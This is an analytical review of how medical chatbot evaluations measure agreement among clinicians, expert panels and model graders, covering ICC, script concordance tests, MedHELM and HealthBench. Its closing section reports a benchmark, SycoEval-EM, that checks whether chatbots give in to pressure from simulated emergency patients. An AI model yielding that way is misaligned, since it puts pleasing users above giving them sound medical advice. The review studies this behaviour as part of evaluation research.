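The real raters read the outputs, and Cornelisse and colleagues are probably right that some of their disagreements were only about strength. Merging is reasonable if the question is whether an output is acceptable. But after merging, 20% to 41% of pairs still didn't match. In those pairs, one rater approved and the other disapproved, or one thought the question didn't apply.

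### Studies that report near-perfect agreement

In *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery*, Karaca, Başer and colleagues (2026) had two oral surgeons rate the overall quality of 120 answers from four chatbots on a scale from 1 to 5. The answers were about complications of wisdom-tooth removal. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for the mean of the two surgeons' scores was between 0.904 and 0.930 for each chatbot. Based on the published distribution of these means, the surgeons seem to have given identical scores to 111 of the 120 answers (92.5%).

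The surgeons were mostly choosing between 4 and 5, since the mean score was 4 or higher for 114 of the 120 answers. Using so few grades makes exact agreement easier but doesn't explain the high ICC, which tends to fall when answers barely differ. The ICC was high because the surgeons nearly always agreed on which answers deserved a 4 and which a 5. The OMNI raters agreed less even with their grades merged into two, so the number of grades can't account for the whole difference in agreement.

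Karaca and colleagues then devised a second assessment, including a four-level scale of clinical risk, and the same two surgeons applied it to the same answers. This time they agreed on 119 of 120, with a weighted kappa of 0.979. But the risk ratings varied little among answers from the same chatbot. The surgeons chose "no relevant risk" in 177 of their 180 ratings of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, and "low risk" in 50 of their 60 ratings of Microsoft's Copilot. Guessing "low risk" for every Copilot answer and "no relevant risk" for every other answer would have matched about 95% of the ratings.

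That matters because the surgeons may have been able to tell which system wrote each answer. Karaca and colleagues removed names and logos but could not guarantee that the source was hidden, and some Copilot answers contained source labels or mentioned Ankara, although the questions had not. If both surgeons recognised Copilot and thought less of it, their agreement would partly reflect a shared opinion of the product. Nothing in the study shows that this happened, and Copilot's answers did leave out more of the required steps. Karaca and colleagues warn that the agreement figures show consistency between two people and do not validate the scale. For harmful recommendations, kappa was 1.000 because both surgeons flagged the same one answer and no others.

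In *Large Language Models in Perioperative Antithrombotic Management*, Durmuş and Bulun Yediyıldız (2026) asked four models how to manage blood-thinning drugs before surgery in 100 invented cases. Two anaesthetists graded each part of the advice from 1 to 5. Weighted kappa ranged from 0.627 to 0.994, and their ratings fell on opposite sides of the midpoint in only 12 of 1,903 pairs.

The task helps to explain this. The models had to make specific decisions, such as whether and when to stop the drug and whether to go ahead with surgery. An anaesthetist is likely to see such a decision as either right or wrong, and 92.7% of all ratings were a 1 or a 5, so the raters had in effect merged the grades themselves. OMNI raters had no such clear-cut choice when they judged how empathetic a Reddit reply was.

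The two anaesthetists agreed less on the more practical question of whether they would follow the advice. One would have followed DeepSeek's recommendations in 46 of the 100 cases and the other in 59. They disagreed in 15 cases, and in 14 of these only the second anaesthetist would have followed the advice. Durmuş and Bulun Yediyıldız point out that the high agreement between these two raters at one centre might not hold across hospitals, particularly for difficult cases.

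Agreement probably also depends on whether raters have a written standard to compare answers with. OMNI raters had to imagine the ideal answer for themselves, and eight of the 15 said they were only "somewhat confident" about doing so. In the second assessment of the wisdom-tooth answers, the surgeons only had to check each answer against a list of three essential steps for that question, and they gave the same score 94.2% of the time. A written standard can't be essential, though, because agreement was also high without one in the surgeons' first assessment and in the anaesthetists' study.

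### One rater or the mean of five

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, show how much the choice of statistic matters. They put 42 patient questions about diabetic kidney disease to six chatbots, and five clinicians graded the 252 answers without knowing their source. The clinicians first had 90 minutes of training, then graded 30 practice answers and discussed their differences before grading the real ones separately. They also had a written standard, based on guidelines, for what each answer should contain.

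The study gives two ICCs for every score:

| What the five clinicians scored | One rater | Mean of five raters |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy, from 1 to 5 | 0.552 | 0.860 |
| Accuracy, from 1 to 5 | 0.647 | 0.902 |
| Overall quality, from 1 to 5 | 0.678 | 0.913 |
| DISCERN, a 16-item form for health information | 0.841 | 0.963 |
| Four checks for author, sources, disclosures and date | 0.850 | 0.966 |
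| EQIP, a 20-item checklist for patient information | 0.855 | 0.967 |

The second column of figures follows from the first. If r is the ICC for one rater, the ICC for the mean of k raters is:

ICCₖ = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. For the accuracy grades, with r = 0.647 and five raters, it gives 3.235 / 3.588, or 0.902, the published value. The higher figure comes from the same grades, so it is not extra evidence that the clinicians agreed.

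The figure of 0.647 applies when one doctor rates each answer, as when a hospital has a doctor check answers before patients see them. About 35% of the variation in that doctor's accuracy scores would then come from the doctor and not from the answers. The figure of 0.902 applies when researchers rank six chatbots by the mean scores of five clinicians, which reduces the raters' share to about 10%. Yu and colleagues compared chatbots this way, so they were right to rely on the higher figure for that purpose.

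Researchers can also use the formula to decide how many raters to recruit. To reach an ICC of 0.90, they would need five raters like these for accuracy but eight for empathy.

ICCs from different studies are comparable only when they refer to the same number of raters. Copilot's wisdom-tooth answers had an ICC of 0.904 for the mean of two raters, almost identical to the 0.902 for accuracy in the kidney study, which was for the mean of five. The two-rater figure implies an ICC of about 0.82 for a single surgeon, well above the 0.647 for a single kidney rater. Other studies publish only the single-rater ICC. *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing varicose veins questions* (2026), which covers 100 answers from five chatbots, reports a single-rater ICC of 0.913 for DISCERN.

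The kidney study is also good evidence that agreement depends on what people are rating. The same five clinicians, with the same training, rated the same 252 answers, but the single-rater ICC was 0.552 for empathy and 0.855 for the EQIP checklist. Checking whether an answer gives a date takes less judgment than deciding whether it is "clearly" or "consistently" supportive. Errors on individual items can also cancel out in a total over 16 or 20 items, much as they do when scores are averaged over raters. A high ICC on a checklist is therefore weak evidence that clinicians would agree on whether an answer is accurate.

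Training is harder to interpret because discussing practice answers can clear up misunderstandings about the form, but it can also lead a group to adopt conventions that other groups wouldn't share, such as never giving a 5 to an answer without a warning. The formula treats the five clinicians as a random sample from a larger pool of similar raters. If they had adopted their own conventions, 0.902 would overstate how well their mean ratings would match those of five clinicians trained elsewhere. To test this, researchers would have to train two panels separately and have both rate the same answers.

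### What studies say about their raters

Many studies don't report enough for a reader to make these comparisons. *Assessing the information quality of AI-generated patient educational materials for diabetes* (Song, Makhdzir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies, of which only 10 gave a figure for agreement between raters and only six reported fully hiding the source of the text. The missing agreement figures may help explain why published agreement is often so high, because researchers whose raters disagreed badly have less reason to calculate or publish a coefficient. The review doesn't test this, and the figures could also be missing because small teams didn't think to calculate them.

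The 71 studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed have similar gaps. Five did not define the qualities their raters were judging, and three did not make clear who the raters were or what kind of clinician they were. Twenty-three used a scoring guide written for that study, while only two relied on an established instrument alone. Researchers most often cited the subjectivity of human judgement as a limitation of their own studies. Some also said their raters had too little training or had trouble telling neighbouring grades apart.

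Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, introduced CHART, a checklist meant to improve the reporting of studies that test chatbots' health advice. They had found 137 such studies from the first year after ChatGPT's release, and fewer than 40% reported basic details such as the date of the questions or the number of chat sessions. CHART has 12 items, divided into 39 parts. One item covers how researchers judged the answers, including what they counted as correct or successful.

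CHART's development process was more demanding than OMNI's. 531 people voted in both rounds of a Delphi survey, and a panel of 48 then discussed any item on which fewer than 80% had agreed. This makes the checklist more likely to reflect a real consensus, although only about half of those invited completed both rounds.

CHART seems to encourage openness. Yu and colleagues followed it and described their raters' training in detail, including the dates. Karaca and colleagues also drew on it, and they state that they designed their risk scale after the first assessment and that nobody has validated it. They published enough of the scores to show how few grades the surgeons had used, which the ICC alone would not have shown. But a reporting guideline only affects what researchers disclose, so a study with two raters and an untested scale can follow it fully and still be weak evidence.

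OMNI addresses a different part of the problem by standardising the grading. All 15 raters said they would use or recommend it again, although they were also investigators on the study. The pilot can't show whether the form improved agreement, since no comparison group graded the same outputs without it. Cornelisse and colleagues say that its purpose is to structure and record expert judgement, not to reach a set level of agreement. The raters' 4,010 written comments help with that, because a low Completeness grade is more informative when the rater has noted which step was missing.

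### Parents and cardiologists

Nearly all these raters were clinicians, even when the text was meant for patients. Only nine of the 71 studies Yang and colleagues reviewed had panels that mixed clinicians with non-clinicians, some of whom were researchers or students. In the diabetes review, three of the 24 studies involved patients or the public. Yu and colleagues had clinicians score empathy, but noted that this measured supportive wording, not what patients would feel.

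Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework*, asked cardiologists and parents of children with heart disease to rate plain-language summaries of notes on 50 children in a cardiac intensive care unit. A language model wrote the summaries, and two of the eight cardiologists and two of the ten parents read each one. On a scale from 1 to 4, the parents' ratings averaged between 3.25 and 3.36 on three questions about helpfulness. The cardiologists' ratings of how helpful a summary would be for a patient's family averaged 2.97.

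The difference was only about a third of a point, but it was statistically significant. The cardiologists were also estimating something that the parents could report directly. Agreement within each group was reasonable, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69 for the cardiologists and 0.75 for the parents. If Han and colleagues had asked only the cardiologists, they could not have told from that agreement that parents saw the summaries differently.

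The parents' ratings can't replace the cardiologists', because a parent may find a summary helpful without knowing that it left out something important. The cardiologists gave the summaries 3.04 for completeness and 2.96 for needing no revision. The sample of parents was also small and perhaps unusually receptive, since some came from a parents' advocacy group and the parents were more comfortable with language models than the cardiologists were. They found the summaries easy to read, although the text was at about a US grade 10.6 level and the instructions had asked for grades six to eight. Parents who struggle with reading might have disagreed. All the parents in the study read about other people's children, so it doesn't show how helpful they would find a summary about their own.

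## Script concordance tests: scoring against a spread of expert answers

When two cardiologists disagree about a summary, most evaluations average their grades or ask a third person to decide, so the final score no longer shows the disagreement. The script concordance test, an exam format used in medical schools, preserves it. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes the format as a way to assess clinical reasoning in ambiguous or uncertain situations. Examinees earn marks according to how closely their judgements match those of a panel of experts.

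Each question gives a short case and a hypothesis, then adds a new finding. For example, a 60-year-old woman is suddenly short of breath, and the hypothesis is a blood clot in the lung. The examinee then learns that she took a ten-hour flight three weeks ago and rates how this changes the likelihood of a clot, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). In other questions, the examinee rates how a finding changes the appropriateness of a treatment or test.

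The panel answers the same questions. The credit for an answer is the number of panel members who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. Suppose 15 experts answer the question about the flight:

| Answer | Experts who chose it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2, much less likely | 0 | 0 |
| −1, less likely | 0 | 0 |
| 0, no change | 4 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| +1, more likely | 9 | 9/9 = 1 |
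| +2, much more likely | 2 | 2/9 = 0.22 |

A majority rule would give full marks for +1 and nothing for any other answer. A unanimity rule would drop the question, and a union rule would give full marks for any of the three answers that at least one expert chose.

These scores don't mean the same as marks on an ordinary exam. Someone who picked one of the five answers at random would average 0.33 on this question, and the 15 experts would average 0.75. To score 1 on every question, a person would always have to choose the panel's most common answer, which few experts would manage.

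Real experts score at about that level. Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009), in *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, tested 70 medical students, 38 residents (doctors training in the specialty) and 47 radiation oncologists. Their mean scores were 51.6, 71.2 and 76.7 out of 100, respectively. Cronbach's alpha, which is high when the same people do well on different questions, was 0.90.

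### Ten language models on concor.dance

McCoy and colleagues used this format to build concor.dance, a benchmark for language models. The abstract of their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, describes 750 questions from ten medical datasets, nine of them previously unreleased, covering different countries and specialties. Each question is scored against an expert panel. For comparison, the team had answers from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified doctors). These totals combine all ten datasets, so most participants probably answered only a small part of the benchmark.

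The preprint tested four models. The final version, which appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025, tested ten, and PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* gives the scores of five:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The models that reason at length before answering matched or beat students on several of the exams, but none reached the level of senior residents or attending physicians. They also scored well below what such models usually get on multiple-choice medical exams, though that comparison is less informative than it looks, because experts don't get close to 100% on script concordance tests either. If every question had the same spread of answers as the one about the flight, o3 would score about five-sixths of the way from random guessing to an average expert,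 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a little under halfway.

The models' most common fault was overconfidence. They chose −2 and +2 too often. McCoy and colleagues also describe them as "failing to recognize when new information should not alter clinical hypotheses". McCoy says in ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* that some of the tuning meant to make models more helpful has made them more overconfident.

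PcMED Project suggests that training a model to reason step by step might make it less flexible when a case is uncertain. Three of the four reasoning models in the table scored below GPT-4o, which answers without that extra reasoning. But the fourth, o3, had the highest score in the table, so this kind of training doesn't necessarily lead to a low score.

All of these models are now old, so the 2025 result shouldn't be taken as a description of current ones. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) included the 750 public questions in a suite of 30 medical benchmarks and tested newer models, among them GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Its main ranking is by win rate, the share of other models that a model beats on each benchmark, averaged over the benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the automatically scored benchmarks, with 0.66, although its predecessor had the lowest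 of the five concor.dance scores above. But script concordance is only one of many benchmarks in the average, so a model could lead the ranking and still be poor at it. The win rate also compares models only with one another, so it can't show whether the gap between models and senior doctors has closed.

### Extreme answers, popular answers and small panels

Critics of script concordance tests object that the scoring method itself penalises extreme answers. Experts tend to avoid the ends of the scale, so an examinee with no medical knowledge can gain marks by avoiding them too. On the question about the flight, random guessing among all five answers earns 0.33 on average, while guessing among the middle three earns 0.48.

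The scoring can also rank answers oddly. Eleven of the 15 experts thought the flight made a clot more likely, but someone who agrees and answers +2 gets 0.22, while someone who thinks the flight is irrelevant gets 0.44.

This matters for concor.dance because the models chose extreme answers so often. Part of their low score may come from using the scale differently from the panel. Merging the answers into "less likely", "no change" and "more likely" and scoring them again could test this. On the question about the flight, the credit for +2 would rise from 0.22 to 1. If the models then scored as well as the physicians, their main problem would be judging how much a finding changes the likelihood, rather than in which direction. Their other fault, treating irrelevant findings as important, would still count as an error.

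Test writers can reply that better questions would fix this. If the panel's most common answer is −2 or +2 on enough of them, test-takers no longer score higher by avoiding the ends of the scale. It is also reasonable to penalise some extreme answers, because a doctor who is almost certain of a clot after hearing about one flight may stop looking for other causes.

A deeper objection is that the scoring treats the most popular answer as the right one. If the two experts who chose +2 knew of a recent trial that the other 13 had missed, their answer would still earn only 0.22. The scoring can also reward contradictory answers. Suppose seven experts say that a finding makes the diagnosis less likely, six say more likely, and two say that it makes no difference. The credits are 1, 0.86 and 0.29. The same finding in the same patient can't make the diagnosis both more and less likely, so at least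 six of the experts are wrong, yet both of those answers earn full or nearly full credit, and "no difference" earns the least.

Defenders of these tests usually argue that they are for situations in which nobody knows the right answer, and that experienced doctors' judgement is the best guide available. Fournier and colleagues openly infer that people who match the panel closely are making the best use of the information. The scores in radiation oncology support this inference, because people with more training did better, but the same result would appear if doctors gradually picked up the habits of their specialty, good and bad. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need cases whose outcome eventually became known.

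Dropping questions that split the panel in opposite directions would remove the most obvious errors. Lambert and colleagues cut 90 questions to 70 in what they call item optimisation. But every such cut moves the test towards cases on which experts agree, much as HealthBench's consensus criteria did, and the format is meant to test people on cases where experts disagree.

Small panels make the credits unstable. If two of the nine experts who chose +1 had chosen 0 instead, the split would be seven, six and two, and the credit for "no change" would rise from 0.44 to 0.86. Recruiting another 15 doctors from the same hospitals could easily produce a shift of two by chance. Small panels are particularly likely to miss rare answers. If 5% of all experts would choose −1, there is a 46% chance that none of the 15 on the panel does, in which case a defensible answer earns no credit.

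Much of this averages out over a long test. With 750 questions, credits that are too high on some are likely to be offset by credits that are too low on others. A larger panel also helps, and Subra, Chicoulaa and colleagues (2017) used 20 general practitioners in *Reliability and validity of the script concordance test for postgraduate students*. Neither remedy corrects for a habit that the whole panel shares, such as ordering more scans than doctors elsewhere do.

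Scores also depend heavily on the questions. *Accuracy of script concordance tests in fourth-year medical students* (Nseir, Elkalioubie and colleagues, 2017) compared about 520 students' script concordance scores with their marks for short written answers about clinical cases. The students averaged 13.5 out of 20 on script concordance and 11.4 on the written answers in cardiology, but 10.8 and 11.4 in gynaecology. A fair comparison therefore requires people who answered the same questions, so o3's 67.8% and the radiation oncologists' 76.7% do not show that o3 is nine points short of a specialist.

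A simpler way to give credit for minority views is to accept the top two answers, as some triage tests accept either of two neighbouring levels of urgency. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* compares models with the votes of the St. Gallen 2025 panel, a group of breast cancer experts. The models' first choices agreed with the panel's on 54% to 64% of questions. When the top two answers counted, agreement rose to between 77% and 89%. Much of that rise is automatic, because accepting two answers on a question with three options raises the success rate of random guessing from 33% to 67%. The 54% to 64% figure is also hard to judge, because if the leading option on a question won only half the votes, half of the panel would fail to match it too.

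### When the reference standard is unreliable

Most medical AI tests still mark each answer as right or wrong. If the panel would have written a different answer key on another day, the system's measured accuracy is either too high or too low.

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, and suppose the panel is right 90% of the time. Three systems could then score as follows:

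| System | Truly right | Matches the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong on 10% of cases, unrelated to the panel's errors | 90% | 82% |
| Wrong on the same 10% of cases as the panel | 90% | 100% |

The second system scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, because it matches the panel when both are right and when both are wrong. The third system copies the panel's mistakes and scores ten points higher than a system that makes no mistakes. A model that learned from the same kind of experts who wrote the key probably falls between the second and third systems, so its score could be too low or too high.

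Having a second panel repeat the work gives a rough idea of how often the first is wrong. If two equally good panels agreed on 82% of the X-rays, and their errors were unrelated, each would be right about 90% of the time. Duggan, Reicher and Shetty (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had six radiologists read each of 1,100 chest X-rays for six findings. They compared single readers, majority votes and panel discussion to see which produced the most reproducible labels. Reproducibility is necessary but doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two panels that both overlook faint nodules will agree perfectly about them.

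In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (2021), Chen, Mermel and Liu propose reserving the term "reference standard" for the best available method of establishing whether a patient has a condition. That can be a widely accepted gold standard or, failing that, a substitute that closely tracks patient outcomes. Researchers who have only a weaker standard should report agreement instead of accuracy, sensitivity or specificity. By this rule, a chatbot that matches the majority view of three physicians on 85% of questions should be described as having 85% agreement with them, not 85% accuracy. This wording makes a reader more likely to ask how often the physicians agreed with each other.

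### Comparing a system with several experts at once

In *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025) compare the system with each expert separately instead of with an answer key. They then divide the result by how well the experts agree with one another.

The study used 360 chats, each between a doctor and a patient. Seven resident physicians and the language models each listed three possible diagnoses for every chat. The team compared lists in pairs, using two measures. Precision is the share of the nine possible pairings of diagnoses that match. Recall is more lenient and counts a chat as a success if any diagnosis on one list matches any on the other.

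The formula is the same for both:

relative score = [(1 − H) × system's best match with an expert + H × system's average match] / [(1 − H) × worst match between two experts + H × experts' average match]

H is a "hardness" setting from 0 to 1. At H = 1, the formula uses only the averages, and a score above 1 means the system is closer to the experts than they are to each other. At H = 0, which Kopanichuk and colleagues call the optimistic form, the formula compares the system's best match with the worst match between any two experts.

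Suppose three experts agree with one another, pair by pair, on 50%, 60% and 70% of cases, and a system agrees with them on 55%, 50% and 45%. The system's score is 50/60, or 0.83, at H = 1 and 55/50, or 1.10, at H = 0. Kopanichuk and colleagues think an optimistic score above 1 qualifies the model to join the panel, because the biggest outlier among the experts is then further from the average expert than the model is. The formula doesn't show this, because it doesn't include the average expert. A system can pass by resembling one expert if two others disagree badly. Adding experts cannot lower the optimistic score.

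Both forms of the relative score also rise when the panel is unreliable. If a fourth doctor joins the example and matches each of the other three, and the system, on only 20% of cases, the optimistic score rises from 1.10 to 2.75 and the stricter score from 0.83 to 1.06. The system's answers have not changed, but even the stricter score now makes it seem closer to the experts than they are to each other. An unreliable answer key usually makes a good system look worse, but dividing by the experts' agreement can make a mediocre one look good. A relative score is therefore hard to interpret without the experts' own agreement beside it.

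In the study, DeepSeek-V3 did best, but its lead over GPT-4o and GigaChat-Max was too small to matter. Kopanichuk and colleagues ruled out two models, one of them Llama-405B, because they scored below 1 on optimistic recall. This is a sound use of the optimistic form, which is so easy to pass that failing it is much more informative than passing.

The scores also depend on a program that decides whether two differently worded diagnoses are the same. It was right on 98% of test pairs, but its other published figures imply that answering "different" every time would have been right on roughly 89%, because most pairs don't match. It missed one true match in ten. Among the published examples, it treats pelvic inflammatory disease and interstitial cystitis (a bladder condition) as the same diagnosis, but acute pancreatitis and a flare-up of chronic pancreatitis as different. Some of these errors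 cancel out because the program also compares the experts' diagnoses with each other.

Half of the chats allowed a more direct test. In these, two experts had acted out a prepared case, and the one playing the patient knew the disease. Researchers could check how often each physician and each model named the disease, and whether the models closest to the physicians were also the ones that named it.

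Other researchers compare a system's error with the experts' own. *General-purpose and medically adapted large language models versus oncologist consensus* compares four models' ratings of immunotherapy videos with the oncologists' consensus. On the DISCERN form, ChatGPT-5.5 was off by an average of 4.65 points and Claude by 5.63, while MedGemma (13.58) and Gemini (16.11) were much further off. The error between experts was 6.51. This comparison probably favours the models a little, because a consensus usually varies less than any one expert's ratings and is therefore easier to match closely. If the consensus behaved like the average of two experts with unrelated errors, a model whose ratings varied exactly as much as one expert's would have an error of about 5.6, which is level with Claude's error and higher than ChatGPT-5.5's.

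Evaluators can also count the model as one more expert and check whether the panel's agreement changes. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) does this for judgements about 24 research papers on microbes and cancer. Agreement stayed about the same with GPT-5 on the panel and fell significantly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models agreed with one another more than the experts did, so a panel of models would look more unanimous than a panel of specialists but would not necessarily be right more often.

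## MedHELM and grading by language models

Researchers who add a language model to a panel of raters still have to recruit the other raters. Many evaluations now replace clinicians in routine grading with a model grader, a language model that grades other models' answers. HealthBench works this way, and so does part of MedHELM, a large collection of medical tests from Stanford University.

MedHELM uses language models as graders mainly because there are so many answers to grade. It has about 6,600 questions that need written answers, and its first round tested nine models, producing roughly 59,000 answers. A clinician who spent five minutes on each would need almost 5,000 hours. The model graders cost about $770 for each model tested, or 12 cents an answer. They can also apply the same instructions to a new model a year later, when a new panel of clinicians might be stricter than the old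 one. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of AI answers in global health, found that model graders agreed with one another more than human raters did. That makes scores easier to reproduce, though not necessarily more valid.

### MedHELM's tasks and its jury

Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, wanted to test models on the daily work of clinicians and hospitals as well as on exam questions. With one clinician's help, they drew up a list of 98 tasks from an earlier review, then asked 29 clinicians from 14 specialties to check it. The clinicians rated its coverage 4.21 out of 5 and sent 107 comments. The final list has 121 tasks in 22 subcategories under decision support, clinical notes, communication with patients, research, and administration.

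MedHELM's 37 benchmarks cover all 22 subcategories, but 15 subcategories have only one benchmark each, which leaves many of the 121 tasks without a test of their own. Fourteen benchmarks are private, so models are less likely to have been trained on them. Most of the 37 have fixed answers that a program can check. The other 13 require free text, such as a discharge summary or a reply to a patient, and a jury of three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) grades the results. Each model scores an answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the final score is the mean of the nine ratings.

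DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini came first among the nine models, all now old, each winning 66% of its comparisons with the others. The nine scored 0.74 to 0.85 on clinical notes but only 0.53 to 0.63 on administration, which Bedi and colleagues attribute partly to language models' strength in writing. The scoring could also explain some of this gap. The jury graded every clinical-notes benchmark, and each juror's average clarity score was above 4.7 out of 5, so a clear but mediocre note earns most of the marks, while a wrong decision about a referral earns none.

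### An ICC of 0.47 against 0.43

To check the jury, 20 clinicians rated 56 answers on the same scales, with at least two clinicians per answer. Thirty-one of the answers were notes based on conversations between doctors and patients, and 25 were replies to patients' questions. Bedi and colleagues also tried two simple programs, BERTScore and ROUGE-L, which measure how closely a text resembles a reference answer. The table gives intraclass correlations (ICCs) with the clinicians' ratings:

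| | All 56 answers | Notes | Patients' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury of three models | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Another clinician | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Bedi and colleagues conclude that the jury agreed with clinicians more than clinicians agreed with each other, and that it can therefore save clinicians' time. But the difference is 0.04, and the 95% interval around the jury's figure runs from 0.10 to 0.69. On notes, the jury did worse than the clinicians. BERTScore also exceeded the agreement between clinicians, by 0.44 to 0.43, but it only measures resemblance between texts, and few people would let it replace a clinician.

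The comparison also favours the jury, because its 0.47 is agreement with the mean of the clinicians' ratings, which is steadier than the single clinician's ratings used for the 0.43. An agreement of 0.43 implies a correlation of about 0.27 between two clinicians. If their errors are unrelated, a third clinician compared with the mean of two colleagues would have an ICC of about 0.50. The jury may therefore be slightly worse than a clinician on equal terms, although 56 answers are too few to tell.

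Bedi and colleagues rescaled each rater's scores to the same average and spread before calculating the ICCs, which therefore measure how consistent the raters were but not whether some were stricter than others.

### Macro F1

When a grader marks criteria as met or not met, as in HealthBench, researchers usually report macro F1. They first calculate an F1 score for each of the two marks:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

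For the mark "met", TP is the number of criteria that both the grader and the physician marked as met, FP is the number that only the grader did, and FN is the number that only the physician did. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". Suppose a grader and a physician mark the same 100 criteria:

| | Grader: met | Grader: not met |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician: met** | 74 | 6 |
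| **Physician: not met** | 10 | 10 |

The grader and the physician agree on 84 of 100 criteria. The F1 for "met" is 148/164, or 0.90, but the F1 for "not met" is 20/36, or 0.56, because the grader missed half of the failures. Macro F1 is therefore 0.73. A grader that marked every criterion as met would agree with the physician on 80 criteria, but its macro F1 would be 0.44.

A grader that passes criteria at random, but at the same rate as the physician, gets a macro F1 of about 0.5, so a score of 0.7 is less impressive than it sounds. When the two pass the same share of criteria, macro F1 equals (1 + κ)/2, where κ is Cohen's kappa, so a macro F1 of 0.70 corresponds to a kappa of only 0.40.

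### How well graders match physicians

HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians' marks. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) gives a range of 0.569 to 0.730 for physicians compared with one another, which includes the grader's score.

Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, used the same grader, GPT-4.1, on cases from online medical forums. Two physicians marked 292 criteria from 50 cases. The grader's macro F1 was 0.76, slightly higher than in HealthBench, but the physicians' agreement with each other was 0.89. GPT-4.1 looks as good as a physician in HealthBench and clearly worse in LiveMedBench, mainly because the LiveMedBench physicians agreed much more. The LiveMedBench criteria are specific to each case, such as whether the answer names norovirus as the likely cause. The higher agreement is some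 evidence that specific wording reduces disagreement, but it comes from only two physicians. The HealthBench analysis could not show this because its criteria were general.

A grader can mark most criteria correctly and still score a particular answer unreliably, because errors on single criteria add up. When Yan and colleagues combined the marks into a score for each case, the grader's scores correlated with the physicians' at 0.54.

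A grader can also be too strict overall. In *MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations with patients' photographs and test reports, physicians and three model graders marked the same 200 answers by Claude Opus 4.7. The average score was 59.5% from the physicians and 49.3%, 52.0% and 52.7% from the graders. Gwet's AC1 between each grader and the physicians was still 0.81 to 0.83, which many researchers would call almost perfect agreement. AC1 ignores the direction of disagreements, and here the physicians gave credit for things an answer should include more often than the graders did.

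A gap of about seven points matters in this benchmark because Claude Opus 4.7 led Gemini 3.5 Flash by less than six points on another sample of 200 cases. The ranking will hold if the graders are equally strict with every model, but Zhou and colleagues could not check this because the physicians in the comparison marked only Claude's answers.

In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026), two doctors and five OpenAI models graded how firmly 240 chatbot answers told the user to see a doctor, on a scale from no disclaimer to urgent referral. The answers came from four chatbots, and each model's grades were compared with the doctors' for each chatbot. In 19 of these 20 comparisons, the model agreed less with the doctors than the doctors did with each other. Weighted kappa between the doctors was 0.58 to 0.76, depending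 on the chatbot. Between the doctors and GPT-4o, the best model grader overall, it was 0.42 to 0.71. The doctors had no calibration meetings, so shared habits from rater training do not explain their closer agreement.

### Whether equal agreement justifies replacement

The usual argument for replacing clinicians as graders is that a substitute is good enough if it agrees with them as well as they agree with one another. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that deal with patients, uses this argument to defend a jury whose scores were within one point of clinicians' scores 79% to 93% of the time. But the jury's scores for clinical safety were 0.95 points lower on average, which the benchmark's developers consider desirable caution. Counting scores within one point as agreement is a poor way to detect such a shift, because a grader that always scored exactly one point below the clinicians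 would have 100% agreement.

The argument has a deeper problem when some cases are ambiguous. Suppose physicians all agree on 60 criteria out of 100 and split evenly on the other 40. Two physicians will agree on about 80. A grader that gets the 60 clear criteria right and marks all 40 contested ones as met will also agree with each physician on about 80, and so will one that marks all 40 as not met. Both graders pass the test, but the first marks 40 more criteria as met than the second.

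Borgohain and Mariathas describe physicians' disagreement as a ceiling on performance and ask whether that ceiling comes from the task rather than from any particular grader. If it comes from ambiguous cases, reaching it shows that a grader can handle the clear ones. It is very weak evidence of the grader's judgement on the ambiguous cases, where different graders can move a score in opposite directions.

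Some evidence suggests that model graders tend to be lenient on contested cases. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), clinicians and four model graders judged whether 50 answers showed appropriate uncertainty. Kappa between the two independent clinicians was only 0.47. All four model graders were more lenient than the stricter clinician, mostly on questions that the available clinical facts could not settle. Using four graders instead of one did not help, because they shared this leniency.

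High agreement can also hide the loss of a rare category. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), three models and two clinicians judged whether chatbots gave in to pressure from simulated emergency patients. Kappa between the models' majority vote and the clinicians was about 0.94 to 0.96, as high as between the two clinicians. But one clinician classed 5% of the 95 conversations as avoidance and the other classed 11%, while the models' majority vote classed none that way. One model had classed 7% as avoidance, but the other two outvoted it.

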